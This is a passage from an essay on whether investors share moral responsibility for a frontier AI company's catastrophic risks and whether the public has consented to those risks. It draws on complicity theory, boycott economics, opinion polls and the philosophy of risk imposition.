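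Sandbu reaches a similar conclusion by another route. The people who incorporate a company set up a procedure for deciding what to do with their money and commit in advance to the outcome. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert gives the example of a husband who leaves the holiday plans to his wife. The couple then intend to go wherever she has chosen, even if he doesn't yet know where. Later shareholders take the founders' place in this arrangement but lenders never do, which is why Sandbu holds shareholders more responsible than bondholders.

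One reply is that hardly anyone thinks about appointing an agent when they click "buy". Langtry answers that people who sign a contract can bind themselves to clauses they never considered. But people who sign contracts know that signatures work this way, and people who buy shares have no comparable understanding of the moral effect of their purchase. The comparison therefore shows only that buyers *could* authorize a board without meaning to.

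Langtry also considers a shareholder who writes to the board to say that it may not do wrong in their name. He thinks such a letter fails, because the board acts for every shareholder as long as they own shares. For readers who disagree, he offers a weaker conclusion, that shareholders who can't stop the wrongdoing must take active steps to distance themselves from it.

The distribution of votes at Anthropic is a bigger problem for the argument. Langtry relies on shareholders' power to elect and remove directors. A dissenting judge may be in the majority in a later case, but Anthropic's public shareholders can win a vote only if the founders let them. Someone who joins a club in which the founder decides everything has accepted the founder's authority, but it would be odd to say they had appointed the founder as their agent.

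Investors who buy shares after reading the warning may also be authorizing less than it first appears. A delivery company that warns investors its drivers may cause accidents isn't asking them to approve of speeding. Similarly, a fully warned buyer plausibly authorizes the danger that remains when Anthropic builds models as carefully as it has promised, but not carelessness or broken promises. The remaining danger is still a lot to authorize if, as Hubinger says, the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

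### Where the money goes

Anthropic received about $4,900 of every $5,000 that buyers paid in its offering, which it could spend on computers and researchers. Someone who bought shares on Nasdaq at the end of the first day, for $97 each, paid the previous owner rather than Anthropic.

Trading in existing shares can still help a company indirectly. If buyers push up the price, the company can later raise the same amount, or pay its staff the same amount in stock, with fewer shares. A $1 million stock grant to an engineer would take Anthropic about 12,000 shares at $83 but only 10,300 at $97. People are also more willing to buy new shares if they know they can sell them.

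Even new money may make little difference if someone else would have supplied it. Anthropic priced its shares above the planned range, which suggests that many other investors wanted them. Sandbu argues that a single investor cannot stop a company from doing anything by staying out of a large public offering.

### What happens when investors refuse to buy

Economists have studied how much investors can influence a company by avoiding its shares. The main way is by raising its cost of capital, the return that investors demand for their money. Suppose a share will probably be worth $110 in a year. A buyer who pays $100 expects a 10% return. If a boycott pushes the price down to $99, the next buyer expects 11.1%. The company then has to offer that higher return when it raises money, so fewer of its projects are worth doing.

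*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) derives a formula for the size of this effect. It depends on how much of the market's wealth belongs to investors who boycott, what fraction of companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' returns track other companies' returns. In the United States, socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. Returns on the two groups of companies move together closely, so other investors will switch to the avoided companies for a tiny discount.

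With these figures, the boycott raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. On the $91.6 billion that Anthropic raised, that comes to about $4 million a year. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that boycotters would need more than 80% of the market's wealth to have a substantial effect. They also found that a company's share price changed little when it entered or left the index that the largest social index fund follows.

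These results come from large groups of companies and may not apply to one AI developer. Investors who want to own a frontier AI company have few alternatives, so its share price might react more strongly to a boycott. But the remaining investors would have to buy far fewer shares than if boycotters avoided a quarter of the market.

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, asked what companies do if their cost of capital does rise. They measured greenhouse gas emissions relative to output and compared the highest-emitting fifth of companies with the lowest. In their 2024 draft, the average company in the highest fifth emitted 261 times as much as the average company in the lowest. They estimated the effect of financing costs from changes that a company's own emissions were unlikely to have caused, such as good or bad years for the rest of its industry.

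When capital became more expensive, dirty companies polluted more, while clean companies' emissions barely changed. This is probably because cleaner production costs money now and pays off later, so a company short of cash keeps using its old, dirty equipment. The draft compares the insurer Travelers with Martin Marietta, which makes building materials and emits about 1,000 times as much per dollar of revenue. If Travelers eliminated all its emissions, the benefit would equal a 0.1% cut at Martin Marietta.

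An AI company short of money might similarly release models sooner and spend less on safety research. But it might also train smaller models, which would probably be safer. Hartzmark and Shue measured pollution per unit of output, and a company can pollute more per ton of cement while making less cement. They also say their finding doesn't prove that sustainable investing does more harm than good overall, because other effects could outweigh it. Their study gives investors a reason to doubt that withholding money from an AI company would make it more careful, but investors can't use it to predict what the company would do.

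In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compared selling shares with voting, using a mathematical model and no data on real votes. In the model, each company pollutes unless it pays to become clean. Voting works as in Hart and Zingales's Costco example, where a majority who cared even slightly about strangers chose what was best for society.

Selling works less well than voting in the model. When caring investors sell, selfish investors buy some of the shares at a discount, which keeps the price from falling as far. Investors sell only if they care enough. If even the most caring aren't willing to pay most of the cost of cleaning up, nobody sells and no company changes. Selling can also push companies to clean up when the cost exceeds the benefit. But if most investors are selfish, selling works better than voting, because selfish shareholders outvote the others.

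The model assumes that votes are binding and that everyone knows how large the harm is. Neither assumption holds at Anthropic. The founders can outvote public shareholders, so an investor who keeps the shares to vote for caution should expect to lose. Experts' estimates of the danger also differ enormously.

If refusing to buy traded shares barely hurts a company, as this evidence suggests, then buying them barely helps it. But a small contribution to an enormous harm may still matter. Suppose that Anthropic's offering raised the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by one percentage point, or one million expected deaths. A buyer who put in $5,000 supplied about one part in 18.7 million of the money. If the expected deaths are divided in proportion to the money each buyer put in, there is about one for every 19 such buyers.

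If other investors would have replaced 99% of any missing money, the figure falls to one expected death for every 1,900 buyers, or one for every $9.5 million invested. The one percentage point is invented, and by the same arithmetic, buyers would also deserve credit for a share of any lives that the company's models save. But the calculation shows why "my investment is too small to matter" isn't an adequate answer when the harm could be so large.

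### Theories of complicity

Some philosophers think responsibility doesn't depend on making a difference. About 8,000 airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945, and the firestorm would still have happened if any one of them had been absent. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, almost none of the airmen would be responsible for the destruction of the city. Christopher Kutz uses this case in *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2000) to argue that anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for it in some form. On his view, how others should respond to each participant depends on that person's role.

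In Kutz's account, people participate in a group's joint action when they act with the idea of doing their part in it. They need not care about the group's goal, so an employee who only wants a salary still takes part in the company's work. Kutz applies this approach to investors in *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability* (Kutz, 2000). *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?* (Smith, 2014) explains that Kutz doesn't hold shareholders morally responsible for the harmful act itself. Kutz would make them pay, without limit, for damage that the company cannot repair.

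Smith thinks Kutz misapplies his own theory. Smith argues that shareholders intend to take part in the stock market, not in any particular company, so they are responsible only for the gains they make from wrongdoing. This argument fits a trader who holds Anthropic shares for an afternoon, but it is a poor fit for someone who buys them because they want Anthropic to reach superintelligence before its rivals.

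*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution that helps cause, or could help cause, a wrong someone else commits. People who plan and carry out a wrong together are all principals, and each bears full responsibility. Someone whose involvement could have no effect, such as a person who pardons a crime long afterwards, may not be complicit.

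They also criticize Kutz for blurring participating with contributing, according to notes on Lepora and Goodin's 2013 book. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells a crowbar to a burglar contributes to the burglary without joining the gang. In the 2013 book, *On Complicity and Compromise*, they make blame depend on four things, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, combines in a formula:

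blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

Here *R* is the person's responsibility for their contribution, which depends on whether they acted freely and knew what they were doing. *B* is how bad the main wrong is, *C* is the size of the contribution, and *S* is how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the safe at gunpoint has an *R* of zero and deserves no blame. A supplier who knows about the crime but doesn't care whether it succeeds has an *S* of zero but can still deserve a lot of blame.

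Nobody can measure these quantities, but if *B* is human extinction, even a very small *C* can make the product large. A person who doubts that Anthropic is doing anything wrong would set *B* at zero, so even a billion-dollar contribution would add nothing to the first term.

None of these accounts treats profit alone as a reason for blame. Sandbu points out that financial contracts can track a company's share price without involving the company, and that a maker of burglar alarms does well when burglaries rise. Its shareholders profit from crime without siding with the burglars. Profit may still create a duty to give something back, as Smith argues, and it gives investors a motive to overlook danger.

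### Five investors compared

The accounts agree about some investors and disagree sharply about others. The table covers cases in which the company is doing wrong and every investor except the index-fund saver knows about the danger.

| Investor | Where the money goes | Langtry: does the company act on their behalf? | Kutz: do they participate? | Lepora and Goodin: how large is the contribution? |
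| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founding investor | To a company with few other backers | Yes | Yes | Large |
| Buyer at the listing | Mostly to the company | Yes, though the founders' votes weaken the case | Probably | Small |
| Later trader | To the previous owner | The same as for a buyer at the listing | Doubtful | Tiny |
| Business partner with non-voting shares | To the company, sometimes in huge amounts | Doubtful | Yes | Can be the largest |
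| Index-fund saver | Mostly to previous owners, through the fund | Indirectly | Not if unaware | Tiny |

Founding investors bear the most responsibility. A young company may have no other source of money, and its first backers often know the founders personally and influence their plans. Jennings (2025), in *Criminal Investors*, describes how investment can increase corporate crime by paying startup costs, funding growth, or pressuring managers to grow quickly. His example is Done Global, an online clinic that raised money from three venture capital firms. Prosecutors accused its founder of illegally distributing 40 million stimulant pills. Jennings suggests that without this money the company might have grown slowly and stayed within the law, or never started.

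Jennings would prosecute only individuals who knowingly made a substantial contribution to serious crime at a private company, and would exempt investors in listed companies. Building frontier AI is legal, so the proposal applies only by analogy. But the distinction also makes sense for moral responsibility, because a buyer of listed shares usually knows less and contributes less than an early backer.

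Sandbu objects to ranking investors' responsibility by how much they fund a company. On that approach, people who bought new BP shares decades ago would bear more responsibility for its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico than the people who owned BP at the time, which he finds absurd. It does seem absurd for BP, whose early investors couldn't have foreseen the spill, but much less so for an AI company whose first backers discussed human extinction with the founders before investing.

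The theories give different answers about a business partner with non-voting shares. Such a partner appoints nobody, so Langtry's chain of authority is missing a link. But a partner that invests billions of dollars, or also supplies the computers, may do more to make the next model possible than all the small shareholders combined. An account that excused this partner but blamed a pensioner with ten voting shares would be mistaken.

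Langtry uses an imaginary investment company, Grubstake, to discuss people who save through index funds. Grubstake buys small stakes in many firms, and its managers foresee that some of those firms will do serious wrong. Langtry thinks it is wrong to buy shares in Grubstake, because its managers knowingly invest in wrongdoing on each shareholder's behalf. He makes an exception for some workers whose jobs require them to join a particular pension scheme, though they may have a duty to lobby for ethical screening.

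Treating share ownership as agreement to endanger others is harsh on ordinary savers, because almost any broad fund includes some company that does wrong. A saver who sells their share of the fund would hardly affect Anthropic. It seems more reasonable to expect savers to ask the fund to vote for more caution, which takes little effort, than to expect them to sell, even though the vote would probably fail.

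### What a printed warning does to a plea of ignorance

Investors have often been able to say they didn't know what a company was doing. Sandbu accepts that ignorance can reduce a shareholder's responsibility, but adds that shareholders often *ought* to know. Once a company has disclosed a danger in its prospectus, buyers can no longer claim they had no way of knowing about it.

The warning in the prospectus doesn't ensure that investors know about the danger. Someone who read it before buying can't claim ignorance. Someone who bought shares directly without opening the prospectus chose not to know, which is a poor excuse when newspapers were also reporting the warning. A worker whose employer chose the pension fund has a good excuse, because nobody asked them to read anything.

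Lepora and Goodin's formula separates knowing that you are contributing from knowing that the act is wrong. Buyers learn from the prospectus that AI might cause a catastrophe, but not that Anthropic is wrong to build it. A buyer can read it all and sincerely believe that the benefits justify the risk. That belief may reduce the blame if the buyer reached it through honest thought, but not if they adopted it because the shares looked cheap.

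Buyers might also say they relied on the company's safeguards. Jennings proposes that the law protect investors who rely on a company's assurance that it has an adequate compliance programme, or who investigate for themselves before investing. A buyer of Anthropic shares could point to the company's published safety policies. But Anthropic also warned that its safeguards might not keep up, and a buyer who relies on the policies can't reasonably ignore that warning.

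The same warning that protects Anthropic from its buyers' lawsuits therefore makes those buyers easier for everyone else to blame.

### Investors' own reasons

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's initial round, which valued the company at $1 billion. Dai wrote in 2025 that this was to avoid adding to existential risk. Anthropic is now worth about 1,500 times as much, although later share issues would have diluted an early investor's stake.

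Dai worried about endorsing Anthropic as well as about money. The company had invited several people to invest who were known for their concern about AI safety, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit approval. Dai didn't want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were careful enough. As Dai recalled the terms, investors couldn't have voted, because a separate entity would have held the shares and its manager would have cast the votes.

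Another commenter replied that it was fine to invest and then say publicly that this was no endorsement, since one person's money was trivial next to Anthropic's other funding. Someone else answered that early money was much harder to replace, and that much of Anthropic's early talent joined because people who cared about safety seemed to approve of it. Investors who criticize a company also risk losing their place in later funding rounds, and they lose money if they help pass a law that lowers its value. Dai's critic is probably right about someone buying listed shares today, but the case for staying out of the first round was much stronger.

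Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about existential risk, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He has invested in AI companies partly to have a say in their safety. In a 2023 interview, he said he was glad that a company with Anthropic's focus on safety existed, but worried that its existence also amounted to proliferation.

People who invest in the developer they think is safest are assuming it will replace a more dangerous one. Suppose Anthropic has a 30% chance of building superintelligence first, and that a catastrophe would follow 5% of the time if it did and 10% of the time if a rival did. The total risk is 8.5%. If more money raises Anthropic's chance of being first to 40%, the risk falls to 8%. But if the money also makes everyone hurry, and this raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point whoever is first, the total risk rises to 9%. An investor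 can't avoid this by offering money only for safety research, because that would free other money for building models.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. An Anthropic researcher who works on making its models more capable has similarly justified the job by saying it reduces existential risk on balance, but put the chance that this is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at about 25%. Investors who buy the shares for this reason are making a similar bet, and most of them know far less about the company.

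## Whether the public has agreed in some other way

Most of the people a catastrophe would kill have never bought shares in an AI company, but they may have agreed to the risk in some other way. Someone could argue that they accepted it by using AI products, living under governments that allow companies to build them, voting, or answering pollsters' questions.

### Using the products

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use its products every week. They use them voluntarily, and those who seriously objected to the company's work could presumably stop.

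In the Vox essay *AI companies are trying to build god*, the journalist Sigal Samuel (2024) calls this argument misleading. Consent normally means informed consent, and Samuel doubts that most users know the costs and benefits of these systems. Many also feel they have little choice. Samuel would not be on the social network X if journalists weren't expected to be there, and people may use AI because they fear falling behind at work. Even a willing and well-informed user has agreed only to use an existing product, not to the attempt to build a machine that outperforms humans at everything.

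The last of these points is the most convincing, and the contract between OpenAI and its users supports it. As of 2025, the company's terms of use for customers outside Europe provided the service "as is" and limited its liability to a user to $100 or the past year's payments, whichever was more. A user who accepts this gives up part of a claim to compensation, as far as courts will enforce it. But the terms are about wrong answers, payments and disputes, and nobody who clicks "accept" has reason to think they are permitting a future model that could kill them. On Dougherty's test, consent covers what the evidence suggests a person meant to permit, which is very little when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe.

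The reply that users don't know the risks is weaker than it was in 2024. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of the 1,770 American adults YouGov surveyed for Yahoo News in October 2025 thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Evidently, many people have continued to use AI after hearing that it could be dangerous.

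Using ChatGPT doesn't mean that people accept the danger, any more than the labourer in *Smith v Baker* accepted the danger of stones swinging over his head. A worried user who gave it up would lose all of its benefits and barely reduce the risk. Similarly, someone who campaigns for cleaner air may still drive to work.

People can also be good at using AI while knowing little about how companies develop it. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) used scenarios about a fictional chatbot to test what 960 Americans knew about how AI products fail. Participants widely recognized failures they could see in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of problems that began with developers' decisions about design, data and release. The survey didn't cover catastrophic risk, but a catastrophe could also start with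 a decision that users never see.

Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, uses research on human subjects as a model for consent. A volunteer in a drug trial can withdraw and stop taking the drug, but a user who closes their OpenAI account faces the same danger as before.

By OpenAI's figure, about 7 billion people don't use its products in a given week. Some use a competitor's, but billions use none, including the roughly 2.2 billion people who were still offline in 2025. Even if using ChatGPT counted as consent, that consent would cover only the users' own claims.

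### Silence and residence

Perhaps people consent by raising no objection. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory, whether by owning land or just travelling on the highway, gives *tacit consent* to obey its laws.

David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on small daily wages cannot freely choose to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep. By Locke's reasoning, the man consents to the captain's authority when he stays on board, even though he could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning.

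Locke was explaining why people must obey a government that protects them. Even if he was right, living in California would commit someone to obeying California's laws, not to bearing whatever risks a local company creates. Hume's objection is also stronger here than in its original setting, because a peasant with enough money could have emigrated, but no amount of money would let anyone move out of reach of a global catastrophe.

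Silence sometimes amounts to consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who tells a board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the board has agreed. Simmons explains that the silence counts as consent because the members know the chairman is asking for their consent, have a definite time to object, and can do so easily and without suffering much for it.

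Nobody has presented the risk from frontier AI to the public in this way. People had no deadline for objecting and no office to send their objections to. Some have objected anyway, including protesters outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco in September 2026 and marchers in central London in November.

### Elections and laws

American voters have come closest to giving AI companies permission. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump won the election, repealed the order and in 2025 published a plan to speed up AI development. He had some democratic authority for the repeal because he had won on a platform that promised it. In September 2026 he rejected calls for a slower pace, including one from Dario Amodei, because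 "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

It is less clear how far that authority extends to the companies. Most new activities are legal until a legislature thinks to regulate them, so the absence of a ban is not approval. Governments that have regulated frontier AI have mostly left the companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of the safety framework it makes them publish. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving regulators a framework that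 meets the code's criteria.

A drug regulator reviews a medicine's trials before permitting or refusing its sale. Neither California nor the EU makes that kind of decision about each frontier model. If either did, its approval would not mean that every citizen had consented, but an accountable official would at least have judged the risk on the public's behalf.

Governments also support AI companies by buying from them. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts are a clearer endorsement of the use of these companies' models than the absence of a ban is, but they probably do not authorize whatever the companies build next.

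Häggström argues that AI companies shouldn't carry out their plans without collective consent from the population. He thinks such consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. He wrote in August 2025 that neither condition held.

By the autumn of 2026, according to Hendrix, Democrats were using Trump's resistance to AI regulation as a line of attack in the midterm elections. But Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that when pollsters asked 1,502 registered voters that September which of 13 issues they cared about, AI came last. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) draws on research showing that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions determine policy more than a popular mandate does.

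A candidate can win an election without a mandate on AI. Suppose 77 of 100 voters want AI to slow down, but only 4 choose a candidate for that reason. The other 96 vote on prices, immigration and other issues, and split 51 to 45 for a candidate who wants AI to speed up. That candidate wins 51 to 49, although 77 of the voters disagree with them about AI.

Even an ideal American election would leave out nearly everyone on Earth. About 77 million people voted for Trump in 2024, which is less than 1% of the world's population. Other governments can restrict what AI companies sell to their citizens, but they can't easily stop a company in San Francisco from training a model that endangers those citizens. They could negotiate a treaty. Samuel points to the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons as attempts to govern other technologies that threaten everyone. A treaty on AI would bring in more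 governments, though people in a dictatorship would have little more say if their ruler signed it.

Children make up almost three in ten of the world's people, and very few of them can vote. A government may decide for them, but it should act in their interests, as a guardian would. Children's interests can differ from those of adult voters, since a ten-year-old has decades more life to lose than most voters do.

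### Opinion polls

Voters in an election choose between candidates, but pollsters can ask people about AI separately from other issues. Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026 on the pace of AI, conducted by Fox News, CBS News with YouGov, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC, and The Economist with YouGov. Their margins of error range from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Choices | Result |
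| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | AI companies should stop development, slow it down, keep the current pace or speed up | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | AI companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
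| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |

Most respondents in every poll wanted AI to slow down or thought it was moving too fast, but the wording made a large difference. Quinnipiac found two and a half times as much support for stopping as CBS News had found a week earlier, most likely because Quinnipiac asked about a temporary stop with a sensible purpose, while CBS News asked about a stop with no stated end. CBS News summed up its result by saying that Americans wanted to slow AI, not stop it.

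People who want AI development to slow down are not always motivated by fear of extinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Support for regulation is broad but uneven. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. These figures appear to come from a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 adults in early 2026. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* calls the survey's partisan gap almost nothing. That understates a 24-point difference,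 though it is much smaller than the 65 to 76 points the article reports for most other issues.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, asked more specific questions when it surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*. Thirty percent thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it could be made safe and controllable, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Transformer disclosed that the institute funds its publisher. The institute's campaigning is a reason to treat the survey with caution, although opinion in the independent polls leaned the same way.

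The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports in its full analysis that half of the respondents expected developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Yet nearly three quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated. People who expect something to happen whatever they say can seem to have accepted it.

Pollsters have asked much less about how large a risk people would accept. On a related question from Quinnipiac, 86% supported and 9% opposed making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but the result doesn't show what probability of disaster they would tolerate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that someone would accept in return for continued AI development, and gives his own as 2%.

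Suppose a pollster asked everyone for their Faust parameter and the median was also 2%. Half the public would have named 2% or less, so going ahead at 2% would expose many people to more risk than they said they would accept. It would also matter whether the 2% was for each new model or for all of them together. Häggström warns that the risk would accumulate if developers accepted 2% for each one. If the risks were independent, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases, since 0.98³⁵ is about 0.49.

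People don't give consent by answering a poll, even a perfectly worded one. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving at the right pace is reporting an opinion, usually anonymously, and has no reason to think the answer permits anyone to do anything. A sample of 2,000 people also can't waive the claims of everyone it represents. If 90% of them praised the companies, we would learn that many people would probably consent if asked properly.

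For the same reason, the 30% who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop did not formally refuse the risk, but they didn't need to, because people keep their claim not to be endangered until they give it up. Polls are more useful against the fallback argument that companies may go ahead because the public would agree if asked. The American results give that argument little support.

They also come from a single country. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, but only 16% of South Koreans were. The question didn't mention catastrophe, so the difference may reflect feelings about jobs and gadgets more than about survival.

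### Demands for public agreement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable. More than 70,000 people have signed it, including five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In its announcement, the institute accused technology companies of pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent".

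The ban stays until scientists are confident that superintelligence is safe and the public wants it, so neither condition is enough alone. The condition on public support does not require every person's consent, which would give each person a veto and, critics object, halt all large projects.

The statement does not define "strong" or specify which public has to agree. If scientists one day agreed that superintelligence was safe, but the 30% of Americans who never want it did not change their minds, at most 70% of Americans would be in favor. That would be a landslide in an American election, but 70% of Americans are only about 3% of humanity.

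In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Organizers of such assemblies usually choose the members by lot and give them time to question experts, which would partly meet Häggström's demand for informed voters. A farmer in Malawi would have the same chance of a seat as an engineer in San Francisco. But the farmer's neighbours would not have appointed the members, so a decision to go ahead would be more like a fair government's decision than like the neighbours' consent. Companies and governments would also have to agree to obey the assembly, and the American government has shown no sign that it would.

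### Whether developers ask

AI companies have said the public should have a say. Daly (2026) notes in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that OpenAI has called for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI. In 2016 Sam Altman said OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. It never held the election. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* uses Altman's remarks to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public's opinion.

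In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit partner had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. That year OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. "Never once" is therefore too strong, because these projects let some members of the public influence how a model behaves. But the participants weren't asked whether anyone should build a more dangerous model.

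One would expect the companies' safety frameworks to contain a limit that the public could accept or reject. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34% and Cohere worst with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%.

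One group of criteria concerned *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk a company will accept, which it should express as a probability and a severity. For example, a company might promise to keep the chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people below 1 in 100,000 a year. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their tolerance, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several judged their risk relative to their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

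The scores measure what the companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, and a young industry would naturally do worse than aviation. But a company that hasn't said how much risk it will take can't have asked the public to accept that amount. Stelling and colleagues point out that such a company still sets a limit in practice through the precautions it chooses, and that outsiders have trouble challenging a limit they can't see.

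### Whether anyone could give informed consent

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that asking the public would not help, because nobody can give informed consent to superintelligence. His argument has three steps:

1. People can consent only to what they understand.
2. Nobody can predict or fully explain what a superintelligent system will do.
3. People who agreed to its development would therefore not understand what they were agreeing to, so their consent would be invalid.

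Yampolskiy defends the second step by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligent system, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but the system is assumed to be smarter than any human. He believes that companies building such systems are experimenting on humanity and that no consent form could make the experiment ethical.

The best reply is that consent doesn't require predicting every step. Yampolskiy accepts that someone who can't predict a chess program's moves can still predict that it will win. A patient can consent to surgery without knowing each movement the surgeon will make. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug may not know the chance that it will harm them, because nobody does, but they can still give valid consent if the researchers explain what could happen and admit what they don't know. A company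 could tell people that superintelligence might cure most diseases or kill everyone, and that experts disagree about the odds. A competent adult can understand that and decide whether to consent.

This reply seems right about whether consent is possible, but it doesn't help the companies much. Volunteers in a drug trial risk only their own health, and researchers usually test the drug on animals first. The Nuremberg Code also lets volunteers quit, but a person who agreed to superintelligence and later changed their mind might be unable to. And nobody has yet asked the public the question the reply describes.

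Yampolskiy's argument has less force against investors' consent to losing their money, because they know that they can't lose more than they paid.

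## When a risk may be imposed without consent

The public has not agreed to the danger from frontier AI, but it hasn't agreed to most other dangers either. American drivers kill about 7,000 pedestrians a year, and they don't need pedestrians' permission to drive. Airlines fly over houses, builders lift steel above busy streets, and anyone who burns coal slightly raises the neighbours' chance of lung disease. If people may impose these risks without consent, perhaps a company may build AI models without it too.

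### Why a right against every risk forbids too much

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls a strict right never to face risk from other people without consent "socially untenable". If everyone had this right, you could forbid me to drive in your town, I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, and we would end up in "a society of stalemates". Even walking would be a problem, because, as Häggström points out, crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.

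The philosopher Robert Nozick saw a difficulty with the obvious repair, which is to apply the right only above some probability, such as one in a million. People who believe in strict rights think stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. They set no minimum size for a theft, so they have no principled reason to set a minimum probability for a harm. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both a threshold and a duty to compensate people whenever someone infringes their rights. It concludes that the right seems doomed unless somebody can explain where the threshold lies.

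Hansson concludes, more mildly, that people have a right not to be put at risk but that other considerations can override it, and the task is to say which. On this approach, an engineer must justify exposing a particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms. Smith, to the risk, and it is not enough to prove that the risk is small in general. Supporters of nuclear power have tended to argue that the risk is small, while opponents have questioned the act of risking other people's lives.

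### The veto problem

Asking Ms. Smith for her consent works badly when a project affects millions of people like her. Häggström describes a dilemma that he takes partly from Hansson. Giving each person a veto would prohibit every large project and halt the technological progress that has made societies rich. Without a veto, some people face the risk against their will, and it is misleading to say they consented. Even if only one person in a million refused, a project affecting the whole world would meet about 8,200 refusals.

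The same problem arises for geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for instance by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, examines three kinds of consent that might make it legitimate:

- Explicit consent means actually asking people. This seems practically impossible when the project affects everyone on Earth, including people not yet born, and nobody can opt out.
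- Implied consent means inferring agreement from risks that people already accept. This requires a common scale for comparing technologies, and it lets the experts who know the scale decide for everyone else.
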